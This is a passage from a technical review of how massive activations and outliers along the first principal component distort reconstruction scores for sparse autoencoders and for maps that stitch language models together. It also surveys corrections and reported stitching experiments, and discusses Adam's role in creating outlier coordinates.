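| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the content. They scored far better on total variance than the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, yet missed more of the content. Error along PC1 was under 0.3% of the total error, so the ratio in the last column was within 0.2% of 1 / (1 − w) in every model.

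Delisle and Tan also found that many of the features that seemed most important did not recur when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

They attribute this to PC1, because an SAE can build one direction from many sets of features. For example, two unit-length features that lie 60 degrees from PC1 on exactly opposite sides add up to a unit vector along PC1. Any such pair works, so each training run can settle on a different one. Removing one feature leaves the part of the other that is perpendicular to PC1 uncancelled, which damages the model and makes the removed feature look important. When Delisle and Tan penalized large feature activations in GPT-2, the share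 of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

The formula for splitting R² also applies to stitches, but the size of the gap may differ because a stitch may reproduce PC1 less accurately than an SAE does. The instability of features shouldn't affect an unrestricted least-squares map, which has only one solution, but a map with fewer training tokens than coordinates could be similarly unstable.

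### The PC1 share depends on the layer and the text

In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. A map that always explained all of PC1 and 60% of the remaining variance would score 0.64, 0.97 and 0.78 at those depths. Someone reading only these scores might conclude that the models agree best in the middle.

The PC1 share also depends on passage length, because first tokens make up a larger fraction of the data when passages are shorter. In the middle of Pythia-160M, the share was 88% with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. R² values from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each study reports its PC1 share.

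Spikes can also make a score too low. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) used SAEs that reconstructed massive activations badly. Fewer than one token in a thousand had these activations, but in layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B, those tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The paper excluded those tokens from the score.

Delisle and Tan found that outliers can either worsen or improve an SAE's reconstruction score. They studied Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs whose developers had removed extremely long vectors from the training data. Across all tokens, one SAE at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B had a slightly larger total error than it would have had by predicting the average every time. Excluding the longest 0.8% of vectors reduced its unexplained variance to 24%. For an SAE at layer 18, the same exclusion raised the unexplained variance from 23% to 33%.

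### What each correction keeps and loses

Reversibly rescaling the data can't improve an unrestricted affine fit, but it can help a restricted one, speed up gradient descent or make the score more informative.

| Correction | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first token | The other tokens, unchanged | Any guidance on how to map the first token |
| Standardize each coordinate | All information, if undone afterwards | Relative sizes, which may reflect importance |
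| Use one scale per layer | Relative sizes within the layer, including the spike's dominance | Only differences in overall size between layers |
| Remove PC1 and add it back | The spike and the content, handled separately | A single map for everything, since PC1 needs its own rule |
| Whiten | All information, if undone afterwards | Variance as a guide to importance, so noise may count more |
| Train on the receiving model's loss | Whatever affects the model's predictions | A cheap, exact solution and some of the evidence about format |

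### Dropping spike tokens

Leaving out the first token works very well in some models and hardly at all in others. Delisle and Tan recalculated the PC1 share in passages of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
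| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Llama 3.1, the correction works only when the text starts with a BOS token. Without one, other tokens evidently spike too. In Gemma 2, excluding all special tokens lowered the share to 14.9%, so padding had probably moved the BOS token away from the first position in many passages.

These results also help explain why Li and Subramani found no dominant direction in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. They recorded activations only for words, so the input may have included a BOS token that was left out of the sample. When Delisle and Tan included the BOS token in the input but excluded it from the variance calculation, they also found little concentration of variance in either model.

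Excluding tokens by vector length is more reliable than excluding them by position. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing vectors longer than five times the median lowered PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. But a map fitted without spike tokens may fail on them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without long vectors, then inserted them into the models for all tokens. The loss in GPT-2 was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary SAE, and the loss in Qwen2.5 7B was 2.87, compared with 2.50.

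A stitch would therefore need a separate rule for the tokens it left out, which in some models could be a stored constant. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average value at that position in the text. This raised GPT-2's loss by only 0.004 and left Llama 3.1 8B's unchanged, but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 2.58 to 4.44. In Qwen, position alone apparently doesn't determine which tokens spike.

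Another way to avoid the problem is to use only one position per text. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that one coordinate holds 32% of the residual variance in Llama 3.1, but that the outlier was absent at the token where the study measured the model's decisions. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted maps between models using only the last token of each prompt. This suits their goal of transferring classifiers and interventions, but a full stitch must also map the activations at earlier tokens, including any attention sinks.

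### Rescaling the coordinates

Standardizing gives every coordinate the same variance, so a few spike coordinates can no longer dominate a ridge penalty or a score. It works less well if the spike is spread over many coordinates, because standardizing each one doesn't remove the correlations between them.

Standardizing also leaves spike tokens as outliers. If a fraction π of tokens have the same huge value in a coordinate and the other values are negligible, the standardized spike is √((1 − π)/π), however large it was before. That is about 10 if 1% of tokens spike and about 32 if 0.1% do. The ordinary values in that coordinate end up close to zero.

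Clipping has a similar limit when its threshold is based on the standard deviation, because large outliers raise that threshold. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clipped the five coordinates with the most variance at three standard deviations from their means, but in its sample the largest coordinate held only about 9% of the variance on average. If a coordinate instead spiked to 1,000 at 1% of tokens, the spike would raise the standard deviation to about 100, and clipping would leave a value of about 310.

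Sudakov and colleagues subtracted a single mean from all the entries of a layer, divided them by a single standard deviation, and reversed both steps after the mapping. This stops layers with large activations from dominating a map trained on many layers at once. It doesn't change the PC1 share within a layer, because it scales every direction equally.

Delisle and Tan tested a similar correction on crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations together. They used four pairs of sets from Pythia-1.4B, such as the streams at layers 12 and 16. When each set had its own scale, only 2–3% of the top 50 features recurred between runs. Removing PC1 from each set raised this to 83–93%. For layers 12 and 16, it also reduced the share of content variance that the crosscoder missed from 35% to 27%. This is the closest of their experiments to a stitch, though both sets always came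 from the same model.

Scaling every token to the same length didn't help much either. It slightly raised the content error in GPT-2 and made almost no difference in Pythia-1.4B.

### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan recommend a method they call bypass, which subtracts each vector's component along PC1, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back before the next layer. Restoring the component is essential, because replacing it with its overall average at every token raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 2.58 to 8.44.

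Bypass cut the content error by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 1–5% in the other models tested. In Qwen, the loss added by the SAE fell by 44%. Part of the reason is that an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 features on PC1 at tokens with massive activations. An unrestricted affine map isn't limited to a fixed number of features, so bypass should help it much less, though it might help a low-rank map more.

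A stitch can't copy the method exactly. An SAE can add back the component it removed, but a stitch has to predict the receiving model's component. One way to do this is

T(h) = P · h_c + b + f(a) · v,

where a is the sending vector's value along its own PC1, h_c is the rest of that vector, v is the receiving model's PC1 direction, and f is a function fitted to data. If the models spike at the same tokens, f could be a straight line or a simple threshold. If they don't, a says little about where the receiving model should spike, and f would also need the token or its position. Delisle and Tan didn't test this extension.

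### Whitening

Whitening rescales the principal components so that they all have equal variance. In Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered an SAE's content error by 39%, while bypass lowered it by 38% with the same number of coefficients. The model's loss was the same with either method. Whitening raised total error to 2.4 times its level without whitening, because the SAE reproduced PC1 less accurately.

The two methods probably did much the same thing. Delisle and Tan limited the whitening by adding 0.01% of PC1's variance to the variance of every component, to avoid magnifying tiny ones. In Qwen, all the content directions together have only about 0.11% of PC1's variance, so at most 11 of them could have more variance than the amount added. Whitening therefore shrank PC1 about a hundredfold relative to most of the content but did little to equalize the content directions.

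*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps a model's final-layer vectors to the input of another copy of the same model. It whitens the vectors before fitting a rotation, so that a few high-variance directions don't dominate the fit. Scale affects this fit even without a penalty, because a rotation can't stretch or shrink individual directions. With Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 82.4% on five tests, compared with 74.9% when ridge regression was used instead. But each map was fitted to at most 64 tokens, far fewer than the number of coordinates, and the paper didn't test the rotation without whitening. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of whitening, or about maps fitted to plenty of text.

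### Training on the receiving model's loss

All these corrections change how much weight each direction gets, but none measures how much the receiving model depends on that direction. In GPT-2, whitening slightly lowered the SAE's content error but raised the model's loss from 4.11 to 4.14, so even content error can be misleading.

Quemy directly compared the variance along different directions with their effect on the output. Pushing GPT-2's final vector along its eight highest-variance directions changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.12. Pushes of the same size changed them by 0.56 along eight random directions and by 6.0 along the eight directions with the most expected effect.

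Which directions matter also depends on the layers that read the vector. When Quemy kept 64 directions at layer 6 of GPT-2, perplexity was 264 with directions chosen by their direct effect on the vocabulary scores and 130 with directions chosen by variance. The first choice did worse because the later blocks use information that the output matrix would ignore. Compressed representations did better when their training loss took the remaining blocks into account. With 32 dimensions, they beat every linear method at all eleven depths tested.

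These gains came from compression, which requires choosing what to discard. An unrestricted affine map fits each output direction independently, so weighting the squared errors by one fixed invertible matrix doesn't change the fit, however well that matrix reflects importance. Training on the model's actual loss can still help, because that loss includes the effects of normalization and reflects how much an error matters at each token. An error that hardly matters at an attention sink may be serious at an ordinary word.

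This kind of training is slower because every step has to calculate gradients through the upper layers of the receiving model, which is why Chen and colleagues used squared error. Success is also harder to interpret, because a map trained on loss might produce good predictions from vectors quite unlike the receiving model's own. A low loss would show that the upper layers can use the map's output, but not that the two streams match.

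## What happened when language models were stitched together, and were outliers to blame?

Researchers have joined language models from the same family, different families and different architectures. Most of the joined models can still write text or answer questions, but they usually do worse than the model that supplies their upper layers. Outliers are a plausible cause of the drop in one case, where a recurrent model feeds into a transformer. In the other cases, the evidence points to inaccurate maps between the models, unfamiliar text or information that the lower layers never supplied.

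### Joining models of one family

Chen and colleagues joined pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They picked a layer in the smaller model and matched it to the layer in the larger model with the highest SVCCA score. Where spikes dominate the variance, this choice may partly reflect how well the two models' spikes match.

The affine maps were fitted to raw activations from 180,000 web texts, each cut to 512 tokens (128 for Gemma), with all special tokens left out. The table gives each joined model's loss on new text, and its last column gives the ratio of the joined model's perplexity to the receiving model's.

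| Lower layers | Upper layers | Receiver's own loss | Joined model's loss | Increase | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% | 2.3 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | GPT-2 Medium, layer 10 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, layer 10 | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% | 1.3 |
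| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 33 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 33 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the weaker model limits how well the joined model performs. This fits the join from GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium, whose loss of 3.08 is almost the same as Small's 3.07. The other five joined models did clearly worse than both of the models they were made from, so the join itself must have caused some of the drop in performance.

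Chen and colleagues also mapped the smaller model's vectors into the larger model's space and straight back, then let the smaller model finish the computation. Its loss rose by less than 1% in every pair. The map therefore keeps nearly everything the smaller model's upper layers need, though this is partly because the training objective rewarded accurate round trips. The damage from stitching probably comes from content that the map places in slightly wrong directions, or from missing content that the larger model relies on but the smaller one never computed.

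Lost spikes can probably explain only a small part of the damage from joining the models. Owen and colleagues' zeroing tests roughly show how much harm a missing spike does. In GPT-2, zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1%, while the two GPT-2 joins raised it by more than 30%. In Gemma 2 9B, zeroing them raised perplexity by 11% (about 0.1 in loss), while the join from Gemma 2 2B raised loss by 0.92. A spike of the wrong size or at the wrong token could do more harm than a missing one, so these figures aren't strict limits.

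The Gemma maps might have produced such faulty spikes. Gemma 2 has its massive activations at the BOS token, a special token, so the data used to fit these maps probably contained no spikes. If the joined model sent the BOS vector through the map, the result could have been far from a real spike. However, the join from Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B has the same weakness, and its loss rose by only 8%.

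### Does the attention sink survive a transfer?

Chen and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small to find a feature that acts on the attention sink. When the feature is active at a token, a later attention head gives more of its attention to the BOS token, which largely switches the head off. They mapped the feature's direction into GPT-2 Medium and removed its contribution to the input of individual heads. Attention to the BOS token fell in at least one head, so the feature had kept its role in that head. The feature also had the opposite effect in GPT-2 Medium, increasing a head's activity, and they could not explain why.

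The experiment changed the input at the tokens that attend to the sink, not at the sink itself. It is good evidence that an affine map can preserve what makes a token attend to the sink, but it doesn't test whether the map can reproduce the spike that creates the sink.

Two other features resemble GPT-2's confidence neurons, which act through the final normalization. These features are large and point in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, and they kept both properties after the transfer. An affine map can therefore preserve some of the ways a model uses normalization, at least within the GPT-2 family.

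### Text that the map was not fitted to

Chen and colleagues used the Gemma 2 maps to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to the stream to push a model towards some behaviour. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web texts used to fit the maps. Gemma 2 9B gave 85% of its responses in German when steered with its own German vector, and 83% with a vector transferred from Gemma 2 2B. For Greek, the figures were 87% and 4%.

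Transfer was also weaker for vectors that controlled how a chat model formatted its answers. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the special tokens in chat prompts, which the map's training data did not contain. The language results are better evidence for distribution shift, a mismatch between the text used to fit the map and the text used to test it. Spikes depend mostly on a token's position, so they would not explain why German transfers and Greek does not.

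### A close match that failed in use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found a much sharper contrast between a good offline score and a useless connection between models. They gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same 396 questions, each with a passage to reason from. They then fitted a linear map from the smaller model's vectors at layer 8 to the larger model's vectors at layer 16, after scaling the target vectors to length 1. Against these scaled targets, the fit was excellent, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and an R² of 0.88.

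They then inserted the mapped vectors while the larger model was answering. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What happened at layer 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.8% |
| Larger model's own vectors reinserted | 8.8% |
| Mapped vectors added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped vectors blended in (strength 0.30) | 4.9% |
| Full replacement, length corrected | 0.8% |
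| Full replacement, length not corrected | 0.3% |
| Replacement with vectors from other questions | 0.6% |
| Replacement with random vectors of the right length | 0% |
| Replacement with zeros | 0.3% |

The mapped vectors had an average length of 0.85, while the larger model's own vectors averaged 68.7. The first block after the join would therefore add an output about 80 times too large relative to the mapped vector, almost erasing it. Correcting the length raised the number of correct answers only from about one to about three, although it should have solved this problem.

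That leaves the direction of the vectors, where a cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees and an error nearly a quarter as long as the vector itself. An R² of 0.88 could also hide larger errors in the content. If PC1 still held 70% of the variance after scaling and the map reproduced it perfectly, the R² for the remaining components would be only about 0.61.

Zhang and Xin did not test the effect of outliers separately, so a damaged spike could have contributed. A map fitted to vectors of length 1 can't learn that a spike token's vector should be much longer than the others. If the correction gave every token's vector the same length, the first token's vector would still have been too short, and later blocks could have turned it away from the spike direction. Repeating the experiment with every token's vector replaced except the first would test this.

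The baseline is also very low, at 35 correct answers out of 396, so the test can show harm but hardly any benefit. The low baseline may also exaggerate the conflict with Chen and colleagues. Their join from Pythia-70M into Pythia-160M produced a working model with 2.3 times the receiver's perplexity, and a similar loss of quality might eliminate nearly all of the 35 correct answers.

### Joining a recurrent model to a transformer

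*NinaXander* joined RWKV and Pythia, the two models whose layers had almost no similarity by CKA. Its adapter handles scale more carefully than Zhang and Xin's map. It standardizes each coordinate at each layer, converts the vector with a small nonlinear network, and then gives each output coordinate its usual mean and spread in the receiving layer. Training used every position in 112-token passages, with no special treatment for the first. The adapter learned to reconstruct both models' vectors and to encode them alike, but its training objective did not include either model's predictions.

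On new text of the same kind, the adapter reached an R² of 0.56 from RWKV into Pythia and 0.59 from Pythia into RWKV. *NinaXander* also replaced the adapter with affine maps fitted separately at each layer. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of multiple-choice science questions where guessing would score about 25%. Every joined model had 32 layers.

| Layers from the first model | RWKV into Pythia, adapter | RWKV into Pythia, affine | Pythia into RWKV, adapter | Pythia into RWKV, affine |
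|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 / 70.9 | 41.9 / 47.5 | 62.2 / 69.2 | 60.2 / 69.6 |
| 9 | 59.0 / 67.7 | 43.1 / 49.1 | 57.3 / 64.6 | 56.0 / 68.0 |
| 17 | 48.6 / 54.5 | 34.8 / 35.9 | 57.5 / 68.0 | 57.5 / 69.6 |
| 25 | 47.0 / 51.1 | 39.4 / 42.7 | 59.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 68.2 |

Pythia alone scored 65.3 and 81.0, and RWKV alone scored 61.8 and 67.0. No joined model matched Pythia, though several came close to RWKV. In some joined models, the upper layers clearly improved accuracy. When *NinaXander* sent the output of Pythia's first five layers straight to Pythia's output matrix, accuracy was only 26.8 and 30.5, compared with 62.2 and 69.2 when RWKV's remaining layers processed it first.

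The affine maps worked about as well as the adapter when mapping Pythia into RWKV, but 8 to 23 points worse when mapping RWKV into Pythia. Outliers could explain this difference. In the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model from which this version of Pythia was fine-tuned, the first principal component holds about 95% of the variance. RWKV may have no comparable spikes, because it lacks softmax attention and therefore the usual kind of attention sink. A map into Pythia would then have to create spikes from ordinary features. An affine map does this badly, while a nonlinear adapter can produce a large value at a few tokens and almost nothing at the rest. A map in the other direction only has to discard Pythia's spikes. Standardizing the coordinates wouldn't have fixed this, because the spike tokens would still be outliers.

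This is the strongest evidence that outliers were to blame in any of the joins described here, but it is circumstantial. *NinaXander* didn't measure spikes, and the adapter and the affine maps also differed in training data, objective and regularization. The effect of depth fits the outlier explanation poorly. A damaged sink should matter less when fewer Pythia layers remain to use it, but the adapter's accuracy into Pythia fell as the join moved deeper.

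Some of the damage came from the adapter rather than from joining different models. *NinaXander* also passed Pythia's vectors through the adapter and back into Pythia. After five layers, this alone lowered SciQ accuracy from 81.0 to 74.8, and using RWKV's vectors lowered it further, to 70.9. After 25 layers, the scores were 70.1 with Pythia's vectors and 51.1 with RWKV's. The adapter's inaccuracy therefore explains more than half of the loss at the shallow join and about a third at the deep one. The rest comes from a combination of conversion errors and RWKV's weaker lower layers. Weaker layers can't be the whole explanation at 25 layers, because RWKV alone scored 67.0.

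R² did not track the decline in accuracy with depth. At the four joins from RWKV into Pythia, R² stayed between 0.555 and 0.575, while SciQ accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

### How unfamiliar text affected the adapter

*NinaXander* trained its adapter only on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. On new Alpaca text, the model with five Pythia layers followed by 27 RWKV layers had a perplexity of 3.85, close to RWKV's own 3.42. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV. The reverse arrangement, with five RWKV layers followed by Pythia layers, had a perplexity of 93.9, compared with 16.2 for Pythia alone.

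An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the first figure from 45.0 to 21.7, which closes just over half of the gap to RWKV in terms of loss. This comparison changes both the type of map and its training text, but the two types performed almost equally on Alpaca, so the training text probably made the difference. Distribution shift is therefore the best-supported cause of the decline from Pythia into RWKV. In the other direction, affine maps fitted to Wikipedia text did no better than the adapter, so unfamiliar text can't be the only problem there.

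On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of the model with five Pythia layers fell from 45.0 to 34.8 when passage length increased from 512 to 2,048 tokens, so longer passages did not cause the poor results.

### Can models be joined only at the top?

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) concluded that language models are compatible only in their last one or two layers. They used ridge regression to map one model's final vectors to another's, then chose each next token with the second model's output matrix. Some of these combinations produced coherent text. To test other depths, they fitted maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several layers and tested the combinations on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

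| Where they fitted the map | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up | 0% | 0% |
| One layer below the top | 67% | 0% |
| Top | 70% | 58% |

Qwen alone scored 70% and Llama alone scored 58%, so at the top each combination exactly matched its sending model's score. By that point the sending model had presumably computed its answer, and the map only had to convert it for the other model's output matrix.

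The zeros at the middle layers seem to contradict the joins by Chen and colleagues and *NinaXander*, which worked at middle depths. The results may differ because Gorbett and Jana didn't run the receiving model's remaining layers after the map. They describe decoding the mapped vectors through that model's output matrix and don't mention running those layers. If the layers did not run, the test resembles a logit lens, which often fails at middle layers even with a model's own vectors, so a perfect map could also have scored 0%. Decoding the receiving model's own middle-layer vectors in the same way would show whether the map caused the zeros.

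Gorbett and Jana argue that the maps were not the problem, because even at the middle layers they fitted the training data to machine precision. But a map with a few thousand inputs can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs of vectors exactly, and the researchers' tests on another pair of models gave errors well above zero. The reported precision is probably that of the solver's solution to its equations, not of the maps' predictions.

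Missing computation is a better explanation than outliers, although spikes match part of the depth pattern. Llama 3 8B cancels its spike in its last layer, and its vectors became usable only after that layer. However, Qwen's vectors gave 67% when mapped to the layer below, where Llama's spike is still present. Also, if no further attention layers ran, the first token's vector could have affected the answer only by influencing the fit of the map.

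Their other experiments also show that the sending model's knowledge matters. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B share a tokenizer, and on their own they scored 42% and 58%. Joining the smaller model to the larger one's output matrix gave only 36%. Among 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way. When they split it differently, the map has to pair vectors that stand for different pieces of text.

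### Joins at middle layers

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) ran the receiving model's remaining layers, and the joins worked over a wide range of depths. They trained linear maps on raw activations from OPT and Pythia models to minimize the joined model's next-token loss. They also joined Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, although they use different tokenizers. The joined models had slightly higher losses than the originals and wrote fluent but not always accurate text. For example, one described functional magnetic resonance imaging, a method for studying the brain, as a way to image the heart.

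The exception was the embedding layer, which Baek and colleagues could hardly join to any other part of a model. A good explanation is that embeddings contain no information about the surrounding words, and a map that treats each token separately can't add it. The join skips the layers that would have gathered this context.

In *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini joined models across the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Performance fell about as much as when both models came from the same family, and combining Llama 3 with Qwen2.5 worked especially well. But in a plot of the main directions of variation, the mapped vectors formed a separate cluster from the receiving model's own vectors for the same tokens. Upper layers can apparently use vectors that look quite different from their normal input.

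### Why a working stitch can mislead

A map trained on the joined model's loss can succeed even if the vectors it produces don't resemble the receiving model's own. *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity) showed this in image classifiers by comparing two ways of fitting an affine map. Task loss matching trains the map to make the joined network classify images correctly. Direct matching uses least squares to fit the map's output to the receiving network's own vectors.

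In one test, researchers fed the output of the last of a network's eight blocks through a map and back in just after the first block. When the map was trained with task loss matching, the network classified images as accurately as before, but a detector trained to recognize normal activations could distinguish the mapped vectors from real ones perfectly. The map had produced unusual inputs that led the later blocks to the right answer, rather than turning late activations into early ones.

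Task loss matching also failed a basic check, that each layer should be most similar to itself. Only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer passed, whereas all of them passed with direct matching. Direct matching was less reliable between separately trained vision transformers. When Balogh and Jelasity ranked layers by the joined network's accuracy, direct matching identified the corresponding layer only 12% of the time.

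*NinaXander* cites a 2025 study in which Smith and colleagues showed that a stitch could connect networks trained on images and on recordings of birdsong, and could even work with randomly generated clusters in place of real activations.

This criticism applies most directly to the joins by Baek and colleagues. They connected the first 16 layers of Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.4B from its third layer on, and suggested that middle-layer vectors still contain information about the original tokens. The map may instead have produced unusual inputs that happened to work. Such a map might also avoid the outlier problem by creating some other vector that later attention heads can use as a sink. A low loss would then not show whether the two models' spikes match.

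If a map fails even when training can choose any affine transformation, the layers are probably incompatible in a way that no affine map can repair. The poor results with the embedding layer are therefore better evidence than the successes at middle layers. Chen and colleagues, Zhang and Xin, and *NinaXander* all fitted their maps to activations, so this criticism doesn't apply to their joins.

### Checkpoints that need no map

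Models with a common origin can often be joined directly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, combining each base model with a version that its developers had fine-tuned on example conversations. Laubrock took the lower layers from one version and the upper layers from the other, and passed the residual stream between them unchanged. All the combinations produced fluent text, with perplexities of 8.2–9.4 for OLMo 2 and 6.0–6.7 for Apertus.

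These combinations performed like their parents when judging whether factual statements were true. They were less predictable when judging whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary, and 10 of 36 scored clearly outside their parents' range. Laubrock measured performance on a scale where 0 is chance and a negative score means that the model tends to get the order backwards. For example, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04, but a combination of the fine-tuned version's first eight layers and the base model's remaining layers scored −0.50.

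Laubrock notes that a small disturbance can reorder judgments that are close to chance, so these scores don't show that the two versions use different formats, but they do show that two compatible halves can behave differently from a blend of the two models they came from.

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's massive activations in place, so the original and fine-tuned versions have the same spikes in the same coordinates, which should make them easier to join. But OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations, according to Owen and colleagues, and its two versions could still be joined. Matching spikes therefore can't be the only reason a shared origin helps. The two versions also share the rest of their coordinate system, unlike separately trained models.

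### Testing whether outliers were to blame

Researchers could hold the first token fixed here too, as in the experiment proposed for exchanged layers. They would run the receiving model on that token alone, up to the layer where the models are joined, and use the resulting vector at the first position. All other positions would use mapped vectors. This would not restore spikes at punctuation marks, and the first token would have to be the same in both models.

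The table shows which cause the evidence best supports for each failure and how much this change should help.

| Join | Best-supported cause | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B | Direction errors or information that the smaller model lacks | Small, perhaps 0.1 of the 0.92 added to the loss |
| Gemma 2 steering vectors for less common languages | Distribution shift | None |
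| Pythia-160M into Pythia-410M | Direction errors | Uncertain, because the length of the first token may also have been wrong |
| RWKV into Pythia | Direction errors, with outliers a plausible contributor | Possibly large, especially with an affine map |
| Pythia into RWKV, on Wikipedia text | Distribution shift | Little or none |
| Middle layers of Qwen or Llama into the other's output matrix | Missing computation | None, if no attention layers follow |
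| Embeddings into later layers | Missing information about context | Little |

The join from RWKV into Pythia is the best place to start, because *NinaXander* has released its adapter and code, so the test would require no new training. If restoring the first token brought the affine map close to the adapter's accuracy, that would be the first direct evidence that a spike caused one of these failures.

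## Would models trained without outliers be easier to connect?

The corrections described so far apply to models that already have outliers. Several groups have trained models that hardly develop any, mostly because outliers make it hard to run a model in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Their experiments show how much the training algorithm and the architecture each contribute to the problem.

### Why do outliers line up with single coordinates?

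A model's residual stream can be rotated without changing its predictions, so no coordinate is mathematically special. A large feature of length A should therefore point in a random direction, with a size of about A/√d in each of the d coordinates. In trained models, a few coordinates are far larger than this. Researchers say such a stream has a privileged basis.

In 2023, Anthropic looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20–60 of these coordinates had values above 6. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, the researchers used kurtosis:

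kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

Here x runs over the entries of one token's vector, and μ is their mean. A high-dimensional vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, while one dominated by a single entry has a kurtosis close to d. Some studies subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

The outliers remained when Anthropic replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had one scale for all coordinates. LayerNorm had been an obvious possible cause because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own scale. Rounding errors were another possible cause because they also depend on the choice of coordinates, but rotating a trained model barely changed its loss.

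Anthropic then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but its vectors had the usual outliers when rotated into the blocks' coordinates. In the second, every read and write used a different rotation, and only small outliers formed. Both models performed as well as an ordinary one. Outliers therefore seem to form in the coordinates in which the weights are stored, mainly when many layers share those coordinates.

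The remaining suspect was Adam, which changes each weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. On the first step, this is close to η times the sign of the gradient, reversed. If the gradient for two weights is (12, 5), Adam moves both by the same amount, along a line 22 degrees from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (13, 0), Adam moves exactly along it. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that Adam separates two rotated copies of a transformer from the first step.

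Anthropic considered the evidence that Adam causes outliers strong but not conclusive. In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus tested the idea by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so it isn't a practical remedy for large models.

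*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising Adam's ε also reduces outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters. This fits the explanation, because a large ε makes Adam divide the updates for all weights by nearly the same number, which brings it closer to SGD with momentum.

### Massive activations need a second remedy

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer designed to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on the model's coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back.

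They combined it with a change to attention called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

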